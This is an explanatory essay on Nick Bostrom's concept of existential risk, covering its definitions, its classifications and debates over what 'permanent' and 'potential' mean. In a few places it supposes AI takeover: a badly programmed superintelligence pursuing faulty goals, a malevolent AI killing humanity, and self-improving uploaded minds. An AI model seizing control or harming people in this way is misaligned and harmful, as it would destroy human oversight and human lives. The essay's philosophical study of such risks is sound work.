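# Existential risk as irreversible catastrophe: Bostrom's concept and the use of attractors to judge technological dangers

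## What Bostrom means by an existential risk

An existential risk is a danger that could bring humanity to an early end, or leave people alive but permanently unable to achieve most of what they might have achieved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this meaning in 2002 and revised his definition over the next decade. Writers on nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence have since adopted the term, though not always in the same sense. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares several rival definitions, some based on extinction and others on lost value or lost potential.

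In most hard cases, whether a catastrophe meets Bostrom's definition depends on whether the harm is permanent. A war could kill billions of people and not meet it, provided that the survivors' descendants could rebuild. The definition can also cover a world government that kills nobody, if nobody could ever remove that government and it prevented humanity from realizing most of its potential.

### Scope and intensity

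*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes the magnitude of a risk by its scope (how many people it endangers), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Scope can be personal, local or global, and a global risk affects all of humankind and its successors. Intensity can be endurable or terminal. An endurable risk may do great damage, but its victims can recover or find ways to live with it. A terminal risk kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their chance of the sort of life they aspire to. For a single person, death, a severe and permanent brain injury, and a life sentence in prison are all terminal.

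In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom drew a grid of six boxes that sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). He put an example in five of them. The theft of a car is a personal risk that is endurable, and death is a personal risk that is terminal. His local examples are a recession in one country, which is endurable, and genocide, which is terminal. A thinning of the ozone layer is his example of a global, endurable risk. He put an X in the box for global, terminal risks and called the risks that belong there existential.

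Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a "Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" as endurable risks because humanity could eventually recover from either. After a ten-year tyranny, later generations could resume science, government and ordinary life, and humankind would still have the same futures open to it. He described both examples as extremely horrible and added that calling a risk endurable does not mean it is acceptable. The term refers only to whether humankind as a whole could recover, not to how much a disaster matters to those who live through it. The Reich could still annihilate the peoples it persecutes, and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, which Bostrom did not count as existential, could be terminal for the cities under attack.

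Duration alone can make an endurable risk terminal. Bostrom counted a worldwide "dark age" as endurable only if it was temporary. If the ten-year Reich never ended, life under it on any given day would be no worse than before, but it would be a terminal risk because the recovery that made it endurable would never come.

### The definition and its revision

In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that, if it came true, would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or else "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reworded this as a risk that such life will meet a "premature extinction" or suffer a permanent and drastic loss of its potential for "desirable future development". An existential catastrophe is an event or process in which such a risk comes true. The broader term "global catastrophe"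 covers any worldwide disaster, whether or not humanity could recover.

Both versions refer to Earth-originating intelligent life, which the 2013 paper also calls "humanity", rather than to *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom saw no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what is worth caring about. He thought it need not be a disaster if people evolved or altered themselves until they could no longer interbreed with anyone alive today, and that permanently ruling out every such change might itself be a disaster. By "intelligent" he meant able to develop language, science, technology and a culture that accumulates. Greaves adds a reason for specifying "Earth-originating". If humanity's descendants flourished on other planets after Earth became uninhabitable, nothing catastrophic in the relevant sense would have happened, whereas the survival of an unrelated alien civilisation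 would not make the end of life from Earth any less of a loss.

The word "premature" added to the definition an exception that Bostrom had already made in 2002. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, but a civilisation that lasts until then and has realised a good part of its potential has not suffered an existential catastrophe. In 2013 he called such endings existential successes. Bostrom calls extinction premature when it comes before humanity has reached technological maturity, which the next part of this section explains.

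The word "desirable" had appeared earlier, in Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009), and it specifies which potential is at stake. A civilisation might realise an enormous potential to build machines and spread through the galaxy while producing nothing of value. Anyone applying the definition must therefore judge which futures would be good, and Bostrom accepts that the concept is partly evaluative. He compares it to "democracy". We can tell that a jar of pebbles is not a democracy without making a moral judgement, but we need one to classify some borderline governments.

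Bostrom's treatment of extinction, by contrast, became more descriptive. In 2002 he conceded that if it were better not to exist, a collective decision to die out would not be an existential disaster. In 2013 he counted every premature extinction of humanity as an existential catastrophe, including extinctions that are relatively benign according to some theories of value. He said that the definition does not require an existential catastrophe to be bad all things considered.

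Bostrom also replaced the grid in the 2013 paper. Scope now has five levels: personal, local, global, trans-generational (humanity for numerous generations) and pan-generational (all or almost all future generations). Severity replaces intensity and has three levels: imperceptible, endurable and crushing (death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life). Existential risks are those that are at least pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity. Bostrom wrote "at least" because he could conceive of worse outcomes: a disaster that also destroyed the surrounding universe's ability to produce intelligent life, or a condition worse than death.

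Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, suspected that ageing prompted the new levels. Ageing kills everyone, so it looks global and terminal on the 2002 grid, even though the human lineage goes on. An intermediate grid, in a 2008 book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, added a "transgenerational" level above the global one. Torres objected that the scope axis now measures space at the bottom and time at the top, which leaves no box for a harmful but survivable mutation that one family passes on indefinitely. Permanence also counts twice, in both scope and severity. The objection to the diagram is sound, but Torres still saw reasons to keep the general conception. The objection is also useful in practice because it separates how many people a disaster affects at one time from how long it affects them. For example, the ten-year Reich and the endless one differ only in duration.

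### Two lists of catastrophes

In 2002 Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes, whose names allude to T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". He measured success by whether humanity reaches "posthumanity", a society of beings whose technology has given them much greater intellectual and physical capacities and much longer lives. In 2013 he drew up four new classes and measured success by technological maturity, which means having capabilities that give humanity close to the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. A mature civilisation could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build superintelligent minds easily and quickly if it chose, even if it had not yet done any of this.

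| Scheme | Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, by accident or by design | A terrorist releases an engineered virus with a long latency and a high death rate |
| 2002 | Crunch | Human life continues, but humanity can never develop into posthumanity | Civilisation falls, and the easily mined coal, oil and ores that a new start would need are gone |
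| 2002 | Shriek | Humanity reaches some form of posthumanity, but a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable | A human mind running on a computer makes itself vastly more intelligent than everyone else and shapes the world to its own wishes |
| 2002 | Whimper | A posthuman civilisation arises, then gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything of value | Competition favours beings that waste nothing on play or other unproductive pursuits, until such pursuits vanish |
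| 2013 | Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity | An asteroid impact kills everyone |
| 2013 | Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | A stable global regime blocks further technological change |
| 2013 | Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that yields little of the possible value and that nobody can feasibly put right | Machines without consciousness replace people, and nobody is left to enjoy the wealth they produce |
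| 2013 | Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and later loses them permanently | A hostile alien civilisation conquers it |

The categories in each row, from bang and extinction to whimper and subsequent ruination, are not equivalent. Bostrom described two whimpers in 2002. One was the slow erosion of human values by competition, and the other was conquest by extraterrestrials in the distant future. His 2013 classification puts destructive competition among machine intelligences under flawed realisation, as a case where humanity reaches maturity in a form that is bound to decay, and puts conquest by extraterrestrials under subsequent ruination. Bangs also differ from extinction, because a bang is sudden and extinction can be slow. A remnant of humanity that dwindled for thousands of years and then died out before reaching maturity would still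 count as extinct.

In the 2013 classification, permanent stagnation can take three forms. In unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its present economic and technological capability and never regains it. In a plateau, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level. In recurrent collapse, each civilisation falls and a new one rises until humanity finally dies out. Humanity recovers from the individual falls, so only the whole sequence is a catastrophe. Bostrom divides flawed realisation into cases where a mature civilisation never puts its technology to good use and cases where it does so for a while and then degenerates.

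Both lists sort outcomes, so the same danger can fall into more than one category. Bostrom's 2002 paper puts a badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than people) among the bangs, because it might kill everyone, and also among the shrieks, because it might take over and pursue the faulty goals its makers gave it. An all-out nuclear war could be a bang, or it could lead to a crunch if the survivors never rebuilt. A repressive world government is a crunch if it keeps humanity from ever becoming posthuman, and a shriek if it presides over a posthuman world but allows only a small part of the good that world could contain. Calling a technology an existential risk therefore means claiming that it could lead to one of these outcomes, and an assessor has to describe how.

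Bostrom set subsequent ruination aside for practical purposes, because people alive now can affect what happens after technological maturity only by influencing whether humanity reaches it and in what condition.

### Why permanence matters so much

The best-known argument for treating extinction as a special kind of disaster comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quoted at length in 2013. Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before it. Parfit thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

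Parfit judged the step from the lesser war to extinction to be the worse one because of the future that would be lost, even though it adds far fewer deaths. In a population of eight billion, the lesser war would kill 7.92 billion people and extinction would kill another 80 million. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and Parfit expected the Earth to stay habitable for at least another billion years, so nearly all of civilised history may still lie ahead. The survivors of the lesser war could have descendants who live through it. Bostrom calculated that a billion people living on Earth at any one time for a billion years makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 (ten million billion) lives of roughly a century each, without any settlement of space.

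The size of the gap depends on one's ethics. Bostrom's calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Greaves notes that it is less clear how to judge extinction under "person-affecting" theories, which tie the badness of an outcome to its effects on particular people, and that extinction may not be bad at all under theories that give strong priority to relieving suffering. She thinks that people who hold such views would probably still want a category for the worst outcomes and would include a permanent worldwide tyranny in it. Bostrom also cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who held that people owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project. On Adams's view, an irreversible end to that project is a grave loss even without adding up future lives, though the view does not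 produce a factor anywhere near 10^16.

Parfit's comparison also assumes that the descendants of the surviving 1 per cent could rebuild. If they could not, the war that killed 99 per cent would also destroy most of humanity's future, and the larger difference would be between peace and that war. Torres makes this point with a different case, a global tyranny that nobody can ever end, which might prevent worthwhile lives as effectively as annihilation. So Parfit's argument, which is about extinction, supports the wider concept only with the added premise that other losses can be just as final.

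Bostrom stated that premise in 2009, writing that existential catastrophes differ from other disasters in that "a comeback is impossible". A pandemic might kill 95 per cent of the world's population and spare a few groups that had isolated themselves in time. Global civilisation would break down, but humanity as a whole could potentially recover. He called such a collapse "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", though he added that perhaps both it and an existential catastrophe should be considered unimaginably bad in moral terms. A collapse after which nobody could ever rebuild an advanced civilisation would be an existential disaster, but he found it hard to think of a plausible one that the human species would survive.

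People have learned to handle fires, epidemics and industrial accidents largely by trial and error, limiting the damage and then changing their methods. They can't do this with a permanent disaster, because it leaves no second attempt. Bostrom concluded in 2002 that people have to foresee existential risks and pay for precautions before an example has shown that the danger is real.

### Risk relative to what is known

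An assessor will therefore usually be judging an event that has never happened and may not be possible. Bostrom's main example is the first atomic bomb. Some of those who worked on it feared that the explosion might "ignite" the atmosphere in a runaway chain reaction. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific leader of the Manhattan Project, ordered a study before the Trinity test. Bostrom suggests that the resulting report may be the first quantitative assessment of a risk of human extinction. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire in this way, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk because people at the time could not rule the disaster out.

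The probability in Bostrom's definition is epistemic, meaning that it depends on evidence. In the 2013 paper it is roughly the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer should have, given what is known at the time. Bostrom compares the situation to a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion. If you cannot tell whether it does, the cave is unsafe for you in the sense that matters to your decision, even if it is empty. The size of a risk can therefore change when someone finishes a calculation, even though only people's knowledge has changed.

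A reassuring calculation does not settle the matter, since it may contain a mistake. Bostrom takes this argument from work by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. The overall probability of a disaster is a sum of two parts:

P(disaster) = P(analysis sound) × P(disaster, if sound) + P(analysis flawed) × P(disaster, if flawed)

Suppose, for illustration, that a study estimates the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that one such study in a thousand has a serious hidden flaw, and that the chance of disaster is one in a thousand if this study is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the total chance of disaster, a thousand times the study's estimate. For very small risks, the quality of the analysis can therefore matter more than its result.

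Bostrom acknowledges a drawback of this way of defining risk in a note to the 2013 paper. People who lived through a plague or saw a comet come close may have had fair grounds, given the little they knew, for thinking that the end was near, and some may even have had grounds for believing that prayer or the persecution of witches would avert it. Taken literally, the definition counts those as existential risks. It also covers a great many other things, since Bostrom wrote in 2002 that nuclear war is an existential risk so long as nobody can be sure that it would not exterminate humankind. A reader therefore learns less from the label "existential risk" than from the probability and the evidence behind it.

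Estimates of total existential risk should be treated with caution. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster, with no time limit, below 25 per cent, but he called this his subjective opinion. In 2013 he reported that people who had examined the question typically gave 10 to 20 per cent for the present century, and said that these estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement.

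### The order of questions

To judge whether a technology is an existential risk, one can break the definition into questions, starting with what would be lost. The loss is measured against the futures humanity could otherwise have had, not against the present. Bostrom would therefore class a world that stayed forever at today's level of comfort as permanent stagnation, even though most people now living in rich countries would find it tolerable. Conversely, a disaster can be the worst in history and leave those futures nearly intact.

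A large enough loss is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent; otherwise it is at most a global catastrophe. Anyone who claims that a loss would be permanent therefore has to identify a mechanism that would keep the world in the bad state when people try to leave it. Bostrom demands as much of anyone who predicts that civilisation would collapse and never recover. One would expect survivors to rebuild sooner or later, so whoever makes the prediction has to explain why they would not. In mathematical terms, the bad state has to be something like an attractor, a condition towards which a system moves from a range of starting points and near which it then stays.

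Once the mechanism is clear, it makes sense to estimate two probabilities: the chance that the world enters the state and the chance that it later gets out. These can differ widely. A regime might be easy to establish but hard to sustain for a thousand years. Bostrom observes that the longer the period considered, the more likely something is to break a plateau or a cycle of collapses.

Bostrom's rule of thumb, which he calls maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. He recommends it as an aid to setting priorities in decisions made out of concern for humankind as a whole, and he grants that there are other moral ends.

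## Deciding whether a loss of potential is permanent

People who accept Bostrom's definition can still interpret the words "permanently" and "potential" in it differently. Suppose a totalitarian government takes control of the whole world, and the chance of its rule ever ending is 1 per cent. The future that humanity would otherwise have had is worth 100. Immediate extinction is worth 0 and so, to keep the arithmetic simple, is a future spent entirely under the regime. If the regime falls, humanity regains the full 100.

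Whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe depends on how we measure potential. The best future that people could still reach is worth 100, as before, but the expected value of the future (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) has dropped from 100 to 1. Judging the takeover by what actually follows would mean waiting, perhaps for thousands of years, and the answer would then depend on luck.

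### Four readings of "permanent"

On the strictest reading, a loss is permanent only if it is physically impossible to reverse. Greaves points out that hardly anything would qualify. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom. Neither the regime nor an asteroid that killed everyone would then cause a permanent loss, so this reading is useless for distinguishing between disasters.

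In 2013, Bostrom used a weaker condition for what he called flawed realisation. In his sense, a mature civilisation is "irremediably" flawed if nobody could feasibly put it right. Feasibility is about what people are able to do, so whether the loss under the regime is irremediable depends on which event has the 1 per cent chance. If it is a volcanic eruption that wrecks the surveillance system, the subjects can only wait, and the loss is irremediable. If it is a successful uprising, they can at least try, though few people would call a plan with a 99 per cent chance of failing feasible.

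A loss can also be permanent in the sense that recovery is very unlikely. The philosopher Toby Ord seems to use this sense in *The Precipice* (2020), where he warned of mistakes "from which we could never recover" and defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book lists its possible forms as extinction, an unrecoverable collapse and a permanent dystopia. But Ord also included cases where "some remote chance of recovery" remains, and he deliberately left the threshold vague, saying only that very little of the potential may be left. A 1 per cent chance of escape is presumably remote enough, but a 30 per cent chance might not be, and Ord's wording is too vague to decide.

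Discussing these passages in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Michael Aird worried that readers would take "destruction" to mean total destruction. He preferred "the destruction of the vast majority" of humanity's potential. He called smaller lasting losses "non-existential trajectory changes", and added that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant.

The remaining reading is the everyday one, that a loss is permanent if nobody ever reverses it. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, objected that this is too demanding, because a disaster could cripple civilisation for a billion years without the loss counting as permanent, if civilisation eventually recovered.

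| What "permanent" means | The 1 per cent regime, if it never falls | The 1 per cent regime, if it happens to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Physically impossible to reverse | Not permanent | Not permanent |
| Not feasibly reversible | Permanent, if people have no workable way to bring it down | The same verdict, if only an accident ended it |
| Very unlikely to be reversed | Permanent | Permanent when judged at the takeover, although the regime later ended |
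| Never in fact reversed | Permanent | Not permanent |

Bostrom used more than one of these readings. He described a flawed civilisation as one that people cannot feasibly repair, but permanent stagnation as a condition in which humanity never reaches technological maturity. Humanity might never reach maturity because it can't or because it never chooses to, and a definition based on feasibility would separate these cases.

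The readings may disagree even about human extinction, quantum fluctuations aside. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the paper by Greaves, argued that extinction might be reversible in the relevant sense, because another intelligent species could evolve. For a repeat of the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, he assumed that the wait for a new intelligent species would be exponentially distributed with a mean of 132 million years, and that the Earth would stay habitable for another billion years. On these assumptions, the chance that no such species evolves in time is e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05 per cent.

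That figure is only as reliable as the estimate of the average wait for a new intelligent species. Grilo took the 66 million years since the impact as a typical interval between such disasters, and doubled it because he thought a new species was as likely as not to evolve before the next one. Human-level intelligence has evolved once on Earth, and a single case is very little evidence of how long it usually takes. Still, Grilo did find a gap in the definition. If "Earth-originating intelligent life" includes any that might evolve after us, then a claim that human extinction is a permanent loss of potential needs an estimate of the chance of a successor, which depends on what caused the extinction. Grilo thought a successor species would have almost no chance of controlling the future if a malevolent artificial intelligence had killed humanity, since the AI would still be there.

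### From extinction to expected value

In a short report, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) tried three definitions in turn and tested them on the case of an oppressive world government. They gave no numbers for this case, so the running example adds some.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord began with the simplest definition, on which an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. They liked its clarity but found it too narrow. In their first test case, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, leaving no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. On the simple definition, the eruption is the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that the takeover did most of the damage, since after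 that something would eventually wipe out humanity.

Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe, as they wanted, because it permanently destroys humanity's potential. They then gave humanity a slight chance of escape. If this takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out something that people should try to prevent for exactly the same reasons. If it is one, and humanity later escapes and recovers, the loss that supposedly made it one was not permanent. They concluded that the problem comes from treating potential as something humanity either has or has lost, when potential comes in degrees and the regime removes most of it.

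Their third definition therefore drops both "permanent" and "potential". An existential catastrophe is now "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". In the running example, the takeover removes 99 of 100 units, so it is an existential catastrophe when it happens, even if there is a later escape.

If the regime has a probability p of ending, the expected value after the takeover is 100p and the loss is 100(1 − p). The takeover is an existential catastrophe if 1 − p exceeds the fraction one regards as large. Greaves suggests 90 per cent and says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a regime qualifies if its chance of ending is below 10 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 50 per cent would also include a regime that has a 40 per cent chance of ending, though hardly anyone would call it permanent.

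The severity of the loss matters as much as its duration. If life under the regime is tolerable, so that an endless future of it is worth 60 instead of 0, the expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 60 + 0.01 × 100 = 60.4. Humanity has lost about 40 per cent of the expected value, which is below both thresholds, even though the regime will almost certainly last for ever. Bostrom's requirement that the loss be drastic has a similar effect. But expected value combines severity and duration in one figure, so someone who sees only that figure can't tell a mild loss that is certain to last from a terrible one that people will probably reverse.

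It also follows that the same future can contain several existential catastrophes. If the regime later improves its surveillance and removes the last hope of escape, the expected value falls from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as a second existential catastrophe because everything that remained is lost, though the absolute loss is only about a hundredth as large as the loss from the takeover. Anyone comparing policies should look at the units lost, since whether a loss counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how much there was to lose at the time.

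The regime might instead fall. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly raises expected value an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better in a story. Their historical example is the origin of life. They call the chance of such an event "existential hope". These terms let us say that humanity suffered an existential catastrophe and then had an existential eucatastrophe, without deciding in hindsight that the takeover was never so serious.

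Greaves explains that avoiding a catastrophe is not always a eucatastrophe. Suppose the takeover has a 1 per cent chance of happening, and the future is worth 100 without it and 1 with it. The expected value today is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1 = 99.01. The takeover would lower this by about 98, while learning that it will never happen would raise it by less than 1, because the good outcome was already expected.

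### What "potential" could measure

Most writers have kept the word "potential". Ord deliberately did not define exactly how the set of possible futures determines potential, and Greaves examines the main options.

Humanity's potential could be defined as the value of the best future that is still possible. By this definition, the regime has not reduced it, because the escape route leads to a future worth 100. Greaves takes this as a reason to reject the definition, using her own example of a global dictatorship with about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. Restricting the definition to "live" possibilities would require using probabilities, since a possibility is far-fetched when its probability is low. Once probabilities matter, it is more natural to use them directly, which leads back to expected value.

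Ord also considered measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves objects that in many of the feared catastrophes, people are not expected to act well. Under this measure, the potential left under the regime depends on who belongs to "humanity". If the rulers do, the best course of action includes their resignation, and the potential returns to 100. If only the subjects do, the potential stays at 1, provided the 1 per cent figure is already based on their trying everything they can. Greaves's objection seems right for a term meant to identify dangers. The measure is still worth calculating, because the difference between it and the ordinary expected value is the part of the loss that better conduct could recover.

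Greaves concludes that "potential", on its best interpretation, amounts to expected value, and that it would be less confusing to say so.

### Judging before or after the fact

One could define an existential catastrophe by its results instead of by expected value, which is a forecast. It would then be an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves considers this definition reasonable too, and it fits the everyday sense of "permanent". Its drawback is that people living shortly after the takeover could not know whether an existential catastrophe had happened, only that there was a 99 per cent probability that it had.

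Existential risk is about the chance of a loss under either definition, so preventing the takeover would reduce it under both. The choice of definition therefore matters less for decisions made in advance than for classifying the takeover if the regime falls.

A definition based on results must also specify which events cause a loss. Greaves imagines someone who helps a stranger across the road. The delay changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later someone who would not otherwise have existed sets up a permanent tyranny. Judged by its results, the helpful act was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this implication a little strange but harmless, since nobody could have predicted the outcome and not helping was just as likely to lead to disaster.

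Nearly all the harm of an existential catastrophe lies in the long future that follows, so one can't avoid the result by counting only the harm contained in the event itself. People do something like this when they count the deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami of 2004 as part of the tsunami, but the takeover of the world might itself kill very few people.

### When bad news lowers expectations

A definition based on expected value depends on whose probabilities are used. An online commenter on *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* complained that the definition leaves catastrophe "in the eye of the beholder", whereas extinction is a fact whatever anyone believes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had said they meant objective probabilities, but did not explain which ones.

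An example from Greaves shows why this question needs an answer. A dictatorship has taken over the world, and powerful AI has made it impossible to remove. Only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else hopes, reasonably on the evidence they have, that the resistance will win. If the truth comes out, people's expectations will collapse, but intuitively the catastrophe was the takeover, because the leak has not made their future any worse.

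Suppose the subjects in the running example think the regime is equally likely to be weak or entrenched. If it is weak, it is certain to fall, and their future is worth 100. If it is entrenched, it has a 1 per cent chance of ending, and their future is worth 1. The expected value on their evidence is 50.5. A leaked document then shows that the regime is entrenched, and the expected value falls to 1, a loss of 98 per cent. The leak is therefore an existential catastrophe if the term covers any event that lowers expected value this much once people take it into account.

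Greaves's remedy is to ask what the leak causes. She prefers counterfactual imaging to conditioning, the usual way to update on evidence. Conditioning keeps only the possibilities in which the evidence appears and rescales their probabilities. Imaging moves the probability of each possibility in which the document does not leak to what would have happened if it had. Leaking a document does not entrench a weak regime, so the half of the probability that belonged to a weak regime stays with a weak regime, though one about which a misleading document has appeared. The expected value remains 50.5, and the leak is not a catastrophe. Imaging on the original takeover does lower the expected value, because the takeover caused the loss.

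Even without this repair, the definition would not give people a reason to avoid investigating. Before they look, good news, which would raise the value to 100, and bad news, which would lower it to 1, are equally likely, so the average is still 50.5. Refusing to look therefore preserves no value, and they might miss the chance to act on what they would have learned. Greaves likewise doubts that calling the leak a catastrophe would lead anyone to spend resources badly, but she prefers a definition that separates evidence of a catastrophe from the catastrophe itself.

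Imaging also allows extinction to count as a catastrophe. If a catastrophe had to change somebody's beliefs over time, extinction would not count, because nobody would be left to change their mind. But imaging leaves a puzzle about past catastrophes. Suppose the takeover happened in 2010 and everyone has known about it since. An observer in 2023 already takes it into account, so considering it again does not lower their expectations for the future. Greaves suggests using the evidence people had before the takeover, which means that an assessment should state the date of its evidence.

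The alternative is to use objective chances and see whether they change over time. These can't come from the lowest level of physics, because if its laws are deterministic, the actual future had a probability of 1 all along and no event ever changes the expected value. Greaves therefore considers the chances that appear in larger-scale descriptions of the world, such as the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, which President Kennedy put at "somewhere between one out of three and even". On this approach the entrenched regime had a 1 per cent chance of ending both before and after the leak. But it is hard to choose the level of description, since chemistry, psychology and political science might each give a different chance. Greaves leans towards probabilities based on evidence but thinks the choice between the two approaches is open. Evidence-based probabilities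 are more practical for someone assessing a new technology, who has to work from evidence.

### What permanence adds to expected value

Greaves still gives permanence some role. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, more than are expected to live after 2200, all of whom live in constant torture. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. The loss of expected value could be as large as the loss from extinction, but the future after 2200 is intact.

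She considers the case unrealistic. The dangers that worry people in practice lower the value of the whole future, and she adds "permanent" to keep attention on them. On her preferred definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that permanently removes most of the expected value of humanity's future, measured against a baseline of immediate and painless extinction.

The word "permanent" brings back some of the old ambiguity. Suppose the 1 per cent regime falls after a century. Looking forward from that day, the future is worth 100 again. If "permanent" meant that expectations never in fact recover, the takeover would turn out not to have been an existential catastrophe, and the verdict would again depend on luck. Greaves can't intend this, because she describes a lucky escape as an existential catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe. Her clause works if the assessor asks, at the time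 of the takeover, whether the loss is expected to extend across the rest of the future. This test counts the loss under the regime as permanent but excludes the loss to the sadist's victims.

### Whose future is desirable

None of these definitions specifies what is valuable. Bostrom wrote "desirable future development", and Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote "value", by which they meant whatever we care about and want in the world. In the example, somebody had to decide that the future without the regime was worth 100.

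Torres argues that no facts could settle a dispute about humanity's potential. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome people's present biological limits, might measure that potential by growth in intelligence and productivity. Others would measure happiness instead of economic output. An anarcho-primitivist might think that humanity will fulfil its potential only by returning to hunting and gathering, and so could welcome the permanent collapse of industrial civilisation.

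Torres also describes a future that is hard to classify without a value judgement. Engineers upload the mind of a religious extremist to a computer. The uploaded mind copies itself, and the copies become far more intelligent than people, kill everyone and build a thriving civilisation across the cosmos. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and achieved everything technology allows. If that is what "potential" means in Bostrom's 2002 definition, there has been no existential catastrophe. Torres suggests defining the term by what happens to the present population or to any future population that we care about. The word "desirable" in Bostrom's 2013 version has a similar effect, since anyone who finds the extremists' civilisation worthless can say that humanity's desirable potential is gone. Neither wording helps people who care about different things agree on whether an existential catastrophe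 has occurred.

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, raise a political form of the objection. They argue that the leading definitions come from an unrepresentative "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that one should maximise the sum of well-being) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now). In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, the broader group to which utilitarians belong. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent were men. These surveys are evidence about who holds such views, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how the wider public would answer. They say that being unrepresentative does not make a view wrong, but that it is risky for a whole field to rely on one such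 view when so much is uncertain.

Their best example is a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's classification, this is an existential catastrophe, in the same broad category as extinction in a nuclear war. They think many people would find it unintuitive to treat the two as morally equivalent.

Under Bostrom's scheme, two outcomes can both exceed a threshold and still differ greatly in how bad they are, and he said that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered. He also had a reply to the charge that he assumes a particular ideal. In 2013 he wrote that our present understanding of value may well be confused, and that people may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes. He concluded that humanity should preserve, and if possible improve, its ability to recognise what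 is valuable and steer towards it. On this argument, technological capability matters because it keeps options open, including for people who have not yet decided what to do with them.

The reply is a good reason to avoid irreversible choices, but it does not show that the equitable world is a catastrophe. If its people could resume technological development whenever they liked, and every generation discussed it and declined, they would still have the ability that Bostrom wanted to protect. Their stagnation would be permanent only in the sense that nobody ever ended it. That fits his description of permanent stagnation, but not if "permanent" means that people could not feasibly reverse it. Ord's version of the case is more convincing because he specifies an "irrevocable relinquishment" of further technological progress. He compares it to parents who choose not to educate their child. The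 child may be content, but the parents have closed off options that the child might have wanted.

People can disagree about values even when the choice is irrevocable. Cremer and Kemp report one estimate of 10^16 future lives if humanity stays on Earth, and another of 10^58 if it fills space with happy simulated minds. Someone who adds up lives and accepts the larger figure will think that a civilisation confined to Earth has lost all but a tiny fraction of the possible value, while someone who gives simulated minds no weight may think that it has lost nothing. Both can be applying the expected-value definition correctly. Cremer and Kemp recommend separating the study of catastrophes from the ethics of which futures are best. If the separation were complete, the study of catastrophes could not determine which non-extinction outcomes are existential, but an assessor can at least describe what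 would happen before judging its value.

Judgements about some outcomes depend less on these disputes. One of Ord's examples of a dystopia that people might want is a world that forever fails to recognise some serious injustice. Someone who isn't a transhumanist can still think it would be terrible to make that failure permanent. Extinction and a brutal world regime are also bad on a wide range of views, though not all. The verdict on technological stagnation in an otherwise good society depends most on the assessor's own ideals.

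### The threshold and past atrocities

Other critics object to how much must be lost before a catastrophe counts as existential. Schuster and Woods argue in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, that Bostrom's threshold is so high that genocide, the slave trade and the world wars all fall below it. They find this callous, and they think it encourages people who study existential risk to neglect work on how atrocities happen and how to prevent them. Bostrom had complained that a database search found fewer than 50 papers on human extinction. When Schuster and Woods searched the same database in March 2020, they found 100 on extinction and 7,166 on genocide.

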